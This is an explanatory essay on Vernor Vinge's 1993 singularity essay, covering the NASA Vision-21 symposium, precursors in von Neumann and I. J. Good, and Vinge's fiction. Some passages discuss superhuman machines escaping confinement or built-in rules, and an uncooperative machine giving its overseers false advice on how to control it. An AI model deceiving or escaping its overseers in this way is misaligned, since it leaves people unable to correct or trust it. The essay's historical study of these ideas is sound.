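# Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity

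## What was the 1993 essay, and who was it written for?

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era* (1993) is an essay of about a dozen pages on the arrival of minds more intelligent than human ones. Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, prepared it for a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He called this event the Singularity. A slightly different version of the essay appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* later that year.

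### Vernor Vinge

Vinge was from Waukesha, Wisconsin. He was born on 2 October 1944 and died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), the obituary in the science fiction magazine Locus, credits him with introducing the concept of the technological singularity. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he retired to write full-time.

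Vinge published his first story in 1965, some years before he began to teach. He told the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that once he had a university post, he wrote slowly, mostly in the summers and over Christmas breaks. By the spring of 1993 his best-known books were the novella *True Names* (1981) and the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which won the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction. Blaschke also asked whether the idea of the Singularity owed more to his fiction or to his mathematics. Vinge could not say, and he did not claim that his mathematical training specially qualified him to reach such conclusions. The essay supports this, since it has no equations. Nine of its thirty numbered sources are works of science fiction, two of them his own.

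### The VISION-21 symposium

Vision-21 was a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, a laboratory for aircraft engines, rockets and space power that was later renamed after John Glenn. Marc Millis, who worked at the centre, explained the group's reasoning in the published proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). He argued that a technology typically follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly after a breakthrough, then hardly at all as it nears its physical limits. Organisations that have mastered a technology tend to keep refining it when they should be looking for its successor. One of his examples was the transistor, which did not come from people who had perfected the vacuum tube. The group wanted a place where engineers could discuss ideas too immature for a formal proposal, and it had already run one symposium, in 1990, on space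 travel in the next millennium.

NASA Lewis and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the 1993 meeting, whose full title was "Vision-21: Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering in the Era of Cyberspace". According to the abstract in NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), its purpose was to encourage interdisciplinary thinking about the science and technology needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Schilling (1992), in *Announcement and CFP*, also described a nearer-term aim of applying cyberspace and virtual reality to space propulsion, power and communication. He posted this first call for papers on 11 November 1992 to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that preceded web forums, and invited one-page abstracts for poster papers, including ideas that others might consider "unconventional or visionary".

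The thirteen contributed papers in the proceedings covered varied subjects, including a simulator for rocket engines, a proposal for colonising the Milky Way, and J. Storrs Hall's "utility fog", an imagined substance that could replace ordinary materials.

For the keynote talks the organisers chose four people who had each made a mark in two fields:

- Vinge, whom the foreword presents as a mathematician, a computer scientist and a novelist.
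- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had also proposed ways of using long tethers for transport in orbit.
- Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center, who worked on the remote control of robots and on the exploration of Mars.
- Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality, active on both its artistic and its technical side.

The line-up changed during the planning. Schilling's November notice listed Richard Voss, an IBM researcher on fractal geometry, but not Krueger. By 31 December, when Chen (1992) circulated a second call in *Vision 21 Symposium*, Krueger had been added and Voss was no longer listed.

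The meeting almost certainly took place in Westlake, Ohio, a suburb of Cleveland, which is the location on the title page of the proceedings. NASA's archive abstract instead gives the location as the Lewis Research Center, probably confusing the sponsor with the venue. The foreword, which the organising committee wrote after the event, lists the venue as the Holiday Inn in Westlake, and Schilling's notice had announced the same hotel four months earlier.

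### The audience in Westlake

The people who heard Vinge were mostly engineers. The printed list of attendees has 75 names, well over half of them staff of NASA Lewis or its contractors. The list is probably incomplete, because it starts at the letter D and omits the symposium's general chairman, Sheila Bailey. The other names include academics, a handful of writers, and the editor of a newsletter on virtual reality. Vinge drew at least one comparison from engineering, likening the approach of the Singularity to the shock that forms in a compressible flow as the flow accelerates through a critical speed.

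The organisers had asked for ideas about the next thousand years of spaceflight, but Vinge told them that humans would be in charge of events for perhaps thirty more years. If he was right, humans would not be the ones making plans for the later centuries. Vinge seems to have felt the contrast himself. Near the end of the essay's opening section, he admits that he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

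There is little record of how the audience reacted. One volunteer's notes from the discussion session with Vinge fill less than a page. They cover sculptors' use of powerful computers, the growth of the Internet, and the risk of a divide between people with and without network access. These topics relate to the parts of the essay about people working with machines, and the notes don't mention the end of the human era.

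That subject came up in the closing panel, which the physicist and science fiction writer Geoffrey Landis chaired. Moravec expected companies to automate themselves completely, from president to factory floor, and people to live in a kind of retirement on the taxes the companies paid. Stoker objected. If machines were going to put humanity out of business within fifty years, she asked, "is that where we want to be?" Krueger answered that people would invent new tasks, and that they had already conceded many abilities to machines without much distress. When Landis asked at the end which technical advance each speaker would like at once, Vinge chose cheap transport of cargo to low Earth orbit, which the engineers could have chosen themselves.

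### The essay in outline

In the essay, Vinge asks whether humanity can avoid the Singularity, whether people can guide it if they cannot avoid it, and what they could hope for at best. He compares its importance to that of the rise of human life on Earth and sees four ways it might happen: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks might wake up together with their users, people and computers might become so closely linked that the users themselves count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He writes that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thinks it may prove technically impossible to build superhuman minds, but that if it is possible, someone will build them, because the advantages of each step in automation are too great for any ban to hold. He also expects attempts to lock up such a mind, or to build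 rules into it, to fail. He is more tentative about guiding the Singularity, but thinks people can still influence the starting conditions. He recommends more work on "intelligence amplification" (IA), which means raising human abilities through computers and networks. In the most favourable case he describes, humans become their own successors and could live as long as the universe allows. He finds even this future so foreign to present ideas of the self that he doubts whether good and evil, in their usual sense, would apply to it.

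Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what requires intelligence in people. In 1993 its successes were narrow. Vinge could point to chess programs that beat almost all human players, and he remarked that the main controversy was still whether a machine could equal a human mind at all.

Vinge bases his predicted date largely on an "amazingly steady curve" in computer hardware over the previous few decades. He took the curve from *Mind Children* (1988), a book by his fellow keynote speaker Moravec. He never uses the name Moore's law, which is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

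The post-human era is Vinge's name for the time after the Singularity, when humans no longer lead events. The outcomes he considered possible for them included physical extinction and a world in which unaltered people live on under the care of greater minds.

### Why "singularity"?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops giving a usable answer. A common example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001 but has no value at x = 0, because division by zero is undefined. Someone who knew only the values to the right of zero could follow the curve upwards forever without learning what lies on the other side. A singularity need not involve infinity. The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton, in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, also counts a sharp corner in a curve, where the height is ordinary but the slope has no single value.

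Physicists run into singularities when they push a theory too far. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that the matter at the centre of a black hole shrinks to a point of infinite density. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, compares this to an earlier model of the atom that also led to singularities. Physicists concluded straight away that the model was wrong, and over the following decades they replaced it with quantum theory, which described atoms more accurately and without singularities. On this reading, a singularity shows where a theory fails and a better one is needed. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking making a similar point, that at a singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down".

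Vinge borrowed this idea of a failure of prediction. He told Blaschke that he first used the word in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He put it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In a passage of that piece reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he called the coming change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Ten years later, his essay dropped the black hole comparison and defined the Singularity more plainly as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

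Neither that definition nor the rest of the essay requires anything to become infinite. Vinge does speak of an "exponential runaway", but exponential growth never reaches infinity at any date. A quantity that doubles every two years is 32,768 times as large after thirty years, which is still finite. (Templeton also describes the climb of 1/x as exponential, which is loose. 1/x outgrows every exponential as x nears zero, and that is why it breaks down at a definite point.) Vinge's own comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals, which is very wide but also finite. People living before the Singularity could not understand the world after it, which Vinge described to Blaschke in 2003 as unknowable "to people on our side".

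Templeton thinks the idea needs a name but considers "singularity" a poor fit, since most people do not know its mathematical meaning and so miss the point of the metaphor. Vinge acknowledged in the essay that he was not the first to apply the word to human history. The mathematician John von Neumann had done so in conversation by the 1950s.

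## What had von Neumann and I. J. Good already said?

The source for von Neumann's use of "singularity" is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article that his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, who founded game theory and did early work on electronic computing, had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

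Ulam does not date the conversation, name a particular technology, or give a year by which the change might come. He does not mention machines or minds more intelligent than human ones. The sentence before this account is about von Neumann's separate worry that people might stop valuing abstract science, and the next paragraph is about his sense of humour. Elsewhere in the article, Ulam describes von Neumann's interest in the nervous system and his unfinished theory of automata, but does not connect either with the singularity.

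The word "singularity" may not be von Neumann's. Ulam puts the remark about abstract science in quotation marks but reports the one about the singularity in his own words. He also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had finished the first draft in haste to meet a deadline (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957). Vinge correctly introduces the singularity remark as Ulam's paraphrase, but then writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which Ulam's text does not establish.

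In mathematics, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning. The size of 1/x grows steadily as x approaches zero, but near an essential singularity a function follows no such trend. However close one gets, its values still come arbitrarily near every possible number. If von Neumann or Ulam meant the phrase in this sense, it described a future that nobody could extrapolate, though "essential" may have been an ordinary adjective.

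Von Neumann's forecasts had a mixed record. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were "amazingly correct". After the war he wrongly thought that another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of the causes of historical events, perhaps under the influence of game theory.

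### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, supplied the cause missing from Ulam's sentence. He first set it out at length in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following June. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. On the last page, Good suggests that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could be used to design a better one. He writes that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

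The version that Vinge quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good based it on talks he had given in 1962 and 1963, and most of its pages are about how brains store memories and represent meaning. The argument itself takes up one short paragraph near the beginning:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
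2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

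Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and he answered two objections to it. The first came from a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until it was no longer recognisable as the original. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost.

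In his conclusions, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His earlier estimates were bolder. In the IBM lecture, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave 1978 but warned that his expectations might be wrong. By 1970 his estimate had moved to the early 1990s. These dates were a well-informed person's guesses rather than projections from a measured trend, and all of them were too early.

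### How Good expected to build and pay for it

Good gave no detailed design, but he expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to be "ultraparallel", meaning that many of its parts would work at the same time, as they do in a brain. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He thought computers would probably become a million times faster than neurons, but he doubted that speed alone could make up for doing one thing at a time. He was not certain, since a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain whose cells sometimes fail.

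Nobody could run wires between so many units, so Good suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the closer the tuning, the stronger the connection.

The machine would learn much as a child does, with a teacher rewarding or punishing its behaviour. Each artificial connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection that contributed to a success would have a small chance of moving up one step, and one that went unused for some time would have a small chance of moving down one. Good wanted the chances to be small so that the machine would not change too quickly to be useful. He also expected it to learn the meanings of words in this way, without its builders first having to solve the philosophical problems of meaning. An ordinary computer alongside the network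 would do the more formal work.

Good treated the cost partly as a joke. Someone named Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world. Good called this sum a "keynes" and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He estimated that artificial copies of all of a person's neurons, at ten dollars each, might cost $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, and thought that even this might be hard to raise without already having the machine.

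The joke contains a real argument, because a millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, and on these figures even a very remote chance of success would justify the spending. But Good also wrote that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, which undermines the calculation. If failure could do as much harm as success could bring benefit, the spending would be justified only if the good outcome were more likely than the bad one, and Good did not try to show that it was.

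### Does skill at design extend to designing minds?

Good's paragraph, which a Gizmodo article calls "a simple and elegant proof", proves something quite limited. If a machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, then it surpasses everyone at designing machines, because the definition already includes that. It is harder to justify the assumption that whatever makes a machine outstanding at other kinds of thinking will also make it good at designing minds.

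People are a counterexample, since they are the most intelligent beings they know of and still do not understand how their own brains work. Good acknowledges this at the beginning of the paper, where he says that designing the machine will require a better understanding of the brain. A machine that learned its abilities through training might understand itself no better. In the IBM lecture Good had recommended some randomness in the initial wiring, partly because this might solve certain design problems "by simply evading them", but engineers who evaded a problem this way would have no solution to teach the machine. In 1962 he proposed to educate the machine and "teach it its own construction", but a machine could know how it was put together without knowing why it works or how to improve itself.

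The definition also compares the machine with "any man", a single person. Computers are the work of many specialists over many years, so a machine better than the best individual engineer could still be worse than the whole profession. Good answered that human committees are slowed by having to communicate through speech, while machines could exchange information so quickly that several of them would act as one.

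Good took the possibility of a ceiling on machine intelligence more seriously in 1962 than in 1965. In the earlier essay he considered that machines might only ever be "fantastically useful" at tasks that need little intelligence and a great deal of memory. In a note he added that any brain above a certain size, natural or artificial, might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. If such a ceiling lay somewhat above human level, an ultraintelligent machine could exist, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

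Good thought there were better explanations for the limits of human intelligence. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without their signals becoming too noisy. The head may be about as large as it can be before a person becomes top-heavy, and a taller body would strain the bones. These limits would not apply to a machine, which is the best reason Good gives for thinking machines could go well beyond us. Even so, he called it only "odds on" that no ceiling exists.

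An editor of the 1962 volume raised a further difficulty in a comment printed after the essay. Some problems might be so hard that even a very capable artificial intelligence would take a long time to make noticeable progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the point applies equally to designing minds. Good himself expected this work to proceed by trial and error. He described the experiments needed to test his theory of the brain as laborious and expensive, and even a machine that thinks quickly would have to wait for such experiments to finish.

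These objections show only that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because the explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before, which he does not address. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who took up Good's argument decades later, recast it as a question about the growth from reinvesting intelligence in itself, and called that question an open problem.

### Whether the outcome would be good

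Good's 1965 paper begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good believed that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He expected it to create social problems but thought it might also solve them, along with those caused "by microbes and men". He acknowledged that the human race might instead become redundant. He also wondered whether a machine might feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle one that had become obsolete.

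Good was blunter in the IBM lecture, where he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, and he worried that there might therefore be very little time between having no good machines and having a great many excellent ones. So he welcomed the more modest work of programming ordinary computers to do intelligent things, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

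By 1962 Good was also thinking about who should control the machines. He wanted the world to end up with only one, under the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He gave no reason for expecting this, and his tone was playful.

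In the 1965 paper, Good requires only that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This is a weaker condition than the aim of serving people, which he had proposed in the lecture. Only a machine that was already cooperating would give this advice honestly. An uncooperative one could give bad advice, and Good does not discuss how people would tell the difference.

### Other forecasts before 1983

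Acceleration also appeared in forecasts that had nothing to do with machines. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over roughly the last two thousand years. In their formula the population is almost proportional to 1 divided by the number of years left before a fixed date. Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the previous one, and the population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, unlike Vinge's. The real population could not follow the curve to the end, and its growth rate has been falling since the late 1960s.

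Others, including the biologist Gunther Stent, whom Vinge cites, expected the accelerating progress to end. By the late 1970s, Hans Moravec was writing about thinking machines that would improve themselves. He was later a keynote speaker alongside Vinge in Ohio.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge compared

| | Von Neumann, as Ulam recalled | Good | Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What accelerates | Technology and changes in how people live | The design of machines, and with it science | Progress in general, including the creation of further minds |
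| What causes it | No cause given | Machines that design better machines | Greater-than-human intelligence of any kind |
| What ends | Human affairs "as we know them" | The need for human inventors | The human era |
| When | No date | Probably within the twentieth century | Between 2005 and 2030 |

Vinge thought von Neumann was still talking about "normal progress", but for Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a surplus of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

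Vinge owes much more to Good than to von Neumann, since he takes from Good the idea that a mind above our level would go on to create others. He complains that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", and argues that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to the passages Vinge quotes but less fair to Good's work as a whole, since Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1958, though only in one sentence. Vinge's extract also stops just before Good's remark that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", which is the closest Good comes to Vinge's idea of a future that people cannot foresee.

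Good and Vinge also differ on what people working closely with computers could achieve. Good expected such partnerships to produce the best intellectual work until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, and he hoped their successes by about 1980 would persuade donors to fund the machine. Vinge thought these partnerships could themselves lead to superhuman intelligence, and that this was probably easier than building a separate artificial mind.

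## How did science fiction lead Vinge to the idea?

Vinge came to the idea through science fiction, and he seems to have worked out most of it before he knew of Good's paper, which he told Blaschke he had "discovered". In an introduction to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which appears in the excerpt on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that as a boy in the 1950s he wanted the future to bring interstellar empires, supercomputers, artificial intelligence and something close to immortality. All of it seemed possible. He later found that these wishes conflicted, because if the artificial minds arrived first, the empires would belong to them.

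### Stapledon and Alfvén

Superhuman minds were already an old subject in fiction. In *Star Maker* (1937), by the British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon, a man leaves his body on an English hillside and travels among inhabited worlds. He joins with other minds until he is part of one that spans the cosmos. The story covers billions of years, and Stapledon tells it like a historian, with hardly any individual characters. The narrator often apologises that human language cannot convey what he understood.

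Vinge told Blaschke that he liked "grand sweep stories" of this kind. His 1993 essay cites *Star Maker* as an example from the time when writers could set such fantasies millions of years ahead. Vinge kept Stapledon's sense of scale but no longer believed that such changes were so far away.

Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote about a much nearer future. His *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), which he published as Olof Johannesson, takes the form of a history of the computer age written long afterwards. By then machines run society, and humans look like a stage on the way to them. A 1969 American paperback had the title *The End of Man?*

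The essay lists Alfvén's book among the works through which "recognition of the cataclysm spread" from the 1960s to the 1980s. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) placed it beside Good's paper as an account of what happens if research on artificial intelligence succeeds. The book cannot have given him the idea, though, because it came out in Sweden in the same year that the American science fiction magazine *Analog* printed his story "Bookworm, Run!", which he had begun four years earlier.

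### "Bookworm, Run!" and the story Campbell refused

In 1962, his last year of high school, Vinge set out to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He thought he might be the first to do so, but in his 2005 talk he credited Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", from March 1962, as the earliest such story he knew of. Vinge reasoned that memory is the retrieval of information, so it seemed to him that hardware should be able to extend human reason too. He says he had no technical knowledge of computers at the time, and thinks this may have been fortunate.

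In the original plot, scientists tried the link on chimpanzees before the human hero. Vinge described it to his younger sister, who said that except for the chimpanzee it sounded pretty dull. So he wrote the story about the chimpanzee and saved the human for a second, "important" story, which he planned to write once the first had made him famous. John W. Campbell, who edited *Analog*, eventually bought the chimpanzee story and printed it in March 1966.

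Its hero, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret complex of tunnels under Michigan in 1984. Scientists have linked his brain to a powerful computer, which raised his intelligence to roughly human level, although one of them puts his emotional maturity at that of a nine-year-old. They connected the computer to the US government's central files to program it, and nobody cut the connection afterwards. The daily flow of data from the files climbs from about ten billion bits to a hundred trillion, until Norman has the whole collection, almost a quadrillion bits (about 125 terabytes). When he learns that reading secret files is a crime, he runs away.

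At first the knowledge mostly gets in his way. When he sees a transport vehicle, its maintenance manual fills his mind and he has to struggle to shut it off. Later he combines scattered facts to work out which people in a nearby town are Soviet spies, and he asks them to help him reach Canada. The army captures them all and learns from the spies that the Soviet Union has been running similar experiments on a dog. Vinge told Blaschke that the ending touches on the consequences of what he would later call a singularity.

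An author can write a chimpanzee of human intelligence because the author is that intelligent too. Vinge could even write Norman's deduction about the spies, since he knew the answer beforehand and could choose clues to fit it. But a human hero who received the same treatment would become more intelligent than both the author and the reader. Vinge later offered Campbell a story of this kind, and by Vinge's account Campbell rejected it with the words "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell died in 1971, so Vinge had met this objection at least ten years before he named the Singularity.

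Vinge came to see the difficulty of predicting the future as a general problem for writers. In his 1987 story collection *True Names...And Other Dangers*, quoted in Leggiere (1998), he says that he tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers could at best "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge". To hang ten is to surf with all ten toes over the front of the board.

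### "True Names" and "Blood Music"

The novella *True Names* (1981), which Leggiere says was written in 1979, comes closer to the idea of the singularity. Its hackers call themselves warlocks and meet in the Other Plane, a computer-generated world where they can take on any appearance. According to the website SciFi Mind, the title comes from tales in which a magician who learns another's secret name gains power over him. A warlock's secret name is his legal identity. Government agents discover that a warlock called Mr. Slippery is Roger Pollack, who lives quietly in northern California, and they force him to help them against a mysterious figure called the Mailman.

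The Mailman is an artificial intelligence that thinks too slowly to hold a conversation at normal speed. In the essay, Vinge cites the novella for what he calls a "far-fetched possibility", that someone could build a mind equal to a human one on weak hardware by accepting that it would be slow.

To fight the Mailman, Pollack and a fellow warlock take over a large share of the world's computing power, and their minds briefly grow far beyond human size. Vinge compares the man who had been Mr. Slippery to "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The comparison shows how large the new mind is but not what it thinks. Pollack then gives up the power and returns to human size, so Vinge has to sustain the illusion for only a few pages.

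Pollack and Norman both gain their abilities through a link to computers, one of the essay's four ways to the Singularity. These two stories do not fit the critic Damien Broderick's (2012) description of the Singularity in the work of Vinge and several other authors, where it "usually begins with artificial intelligence". Vinge was writing about intelligence amplification in high school, three decades before he recommended it to the engineers in Ohio.

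In Greg Bear's "Blood Music", which *Analog* published in June 1983, a researcher engineers intelligent cells from his own blood and injects himself with them to get them out of the laboratory. The cells organise themselves, rebuild his body and spread to other people. Vinge cites the story in his essay as a picture of major changes "happening in a matter of hours". In the 2005 talk, it is his only example of a hard takeoff, which he defines as a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors.

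"Blood Music" appeared five months after Vinge had first written about the Singularity in print, so it did not suggest the idea to him. It may have influenced how abrupt he thought the change could be. The 2005 talk lists the side effect of "some random, innocent experiment" as one way a hard takeoff might begin, which is close to Bear's plot.

### Why the future became hard to write

Writers of hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, start from present technology and ask where it will lead. If they are consistent, they let computing and biology advance along with spaceships, and sooner or later their world should contain minds more intelligent than any human's. Those minds would make the important inventions and decisions from then on. To continue the story, the writer has to know what they would want and do.

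An author can describe a starship without knowing how to build one, because the reader needs to know only what it does. A mind superior to the author's own is a different problem, because it shows itself in its ideas, and the author would have to think of them. If the character is merely quick, the author can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, but extra time does not help with an idea that the author could never have.

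Vinge wrote in the essay that hard science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed possible only for post-human beings, and now, "sadly, even interplanetary ones" did. He thought these writers might be the first people the Singularity concretely affected, and he expected others in creative work to follow. He had heard comic book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He had also noticed that his own ideas, which used to take decades to reach the wider culture, now took about eighteen months. He said he might be losing his imagination with age, but he saw the same thing happening to others.

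None of this is much evidence that superhuman minds are coming. Writers hit the wall once they assume that such minds will arrive, and a whole group of writers could share a mistaken assumption. Vinge told Blaschke that people who thought about technical progress ran into the problem mostly independently, which shows that the reasoning is natural but not that its starting point is true. He did not use the writers' trouble to predict a date. It did lead him to claim that people cannot foresee the world beyond the Singularity, though an author's failure to imagine that world does not establish that nobody could say anything about it.

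### The first statements, 1982 and 1983

Vinge turned the writers' problem into a claim about history on the 1982 panel at Carnegie Mellon University, where he first used "singularity" in his own sense. In a 2001 Locus interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled realising there that if people ever created an intelligence equal to their own, things would very soon be very different. Since "the creative impetus would not be from us", the results would be "in some sense unknowable". Campbell had told him much the same about a single character. Vinge was speaking nearly twenty years after the panel, so his later versions of the idea may have influenced his account, but he also said that he and others had been discussing such ideas before the panel.

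Vinge's January 1983 piece in *Omni* was about 900 words long. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In its best-known passage he predicts that people will "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, compares the result to a black hole, and then turns to fiction. He believes that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" and makes it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He says a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

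Ten years later, Vinge made the same central claim but built an argument around it. He gave a range of dates instead of "soon", described several routes to superhuman intelligence, and discussed whether people could prevent or guide the change. He had also looked for predecessors and found von Neumann and Good.

In the *Omni* passage, the difficulties of science fiction writers come straight after the prediction. The essay discusses them only briefly, as an early symptom of the approaching singularity, followed by the loss of higher and higher level jobs to automation. Vinge told Blaschke in 2003 that the basic idea had stayed much the same since the early 1980s, and that he had changed only how he weighted the technologies that might cause the singularity.

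Other writers were using the word by the end of the decade. In Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), a character credits it to Vinge.

### Two novels that work around the barrier

Vinge still wanted to write about the far future. One work-around he described to Blaschke was the one from *Omni*, a disaster large enough to push civilisation back to technology that an author can describe. For *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) he used a gentler device, the bobble, which he had introduced in *The Peace War* (1984). A bobble is a force field that nothing can penetrate and inside which time stops, so a person who spends a thousand years in one comes out no older.

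In *Marooned in Realtime*, people use bobbles to travel into the future. In the twenty-third century, while some of them are inside, the rest of humanity disappears. The travellers come out to an empty Earth, and fifty million years after the disappearance a few hundred of them are trying to restart civilisation while a detective investigates a murder. Some of the travellers think humanity passed into a higher form of existence, while others suspect an attack. Those who left last have the most advanced equipment and know the most about the final years, but none of them saw the disappearance.

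*Vinge's Singular Vision*, in MIT Technology Review, describes the two novels as proposing a "spike" of change beyond which humanity would be unrecognisable. The bobble lets Vinge place recognisable people after the spike. They were absent when it happened, so they are still human but cannot explain it. Vinge never has to show a superhuman mind, and the reader never learns for certain where everyone went.

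*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) includes superhuman minds, but Vinge keeps them at a distance by changing the laws of nature. In the novel, a mind's place in the galaxy limits how intelligent it can become and how well its technology can work. Intelligence is hardly possible near the centre. Earth lies further out, in the Slow Zone, where human-level minds can exist but nothing can travel faster than light. Starships and trading civilisations flourish in the next region out, and godlike Powers live in the outermost one, the Transcend.

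Vinge had moved the barrier from time to space, so that superhuman minds exist in the same era as humans but in a different place. According to Kirkus Reviews (2001), the zones came from writing his story "The Blabber", when he learned to "turn extrapolations sideways", though the review places the zones in the wrong series. Vinge told Blaschke that he thought of Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, as a counterpart in space to the Singularity, which is an unknown in time.

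The plot begins when human scientists unknowingly release the Blight, an entity that, according to SF Encyclopedia, destroys every thinking culture in its path. In the essay a year later, Vinge wrote that the Singularity might also surprise the researchers involved, and imagined one protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Survivors flee from the Blight towards the slower regions, where its powers are weaker and human choices can still matter. Vinge called the zones "a very tunable restriction on progress", because he could give each part of the story as much technology as it needed. With them he could write about the interstellar civilisations he had wanted as a boy, but only by making what he described to Blaschke as "almost fantastical assumptions".

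## Why did Vinge expect it within thirty years?

Vinge took his date from computer hardware, not from the troubles of science fiction writers. He spread the forecast over the first two parts of the essay and never listed its steps, but it amounts to this:

1. There are four ways in which people might create greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Most of them depend on better computer hardware.
3. Hardware has improved steadily for decades and will keep improving.
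4. At this rate, computers will match the processing power of a human brain in ten to forty years.
5. Once the hardware exists, someone will work out how to make a mind run on it.
6. Superhuman intelligence will therefore arrive between about 2005 and 2030.

Vinge relies on Moravec and other specialists for his estimate of ten to forty years. He assumes that hardware will keep improving and that software will follow.

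### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge's essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence, and three of them start with human minds. An awakened network would only have to link the minds of its users, and the other two routes are intimate connections between people and computers and biological improvements to the brain. The fourth route is an awakened computer, which would require a machine with roughly the power of a brain and the right program.

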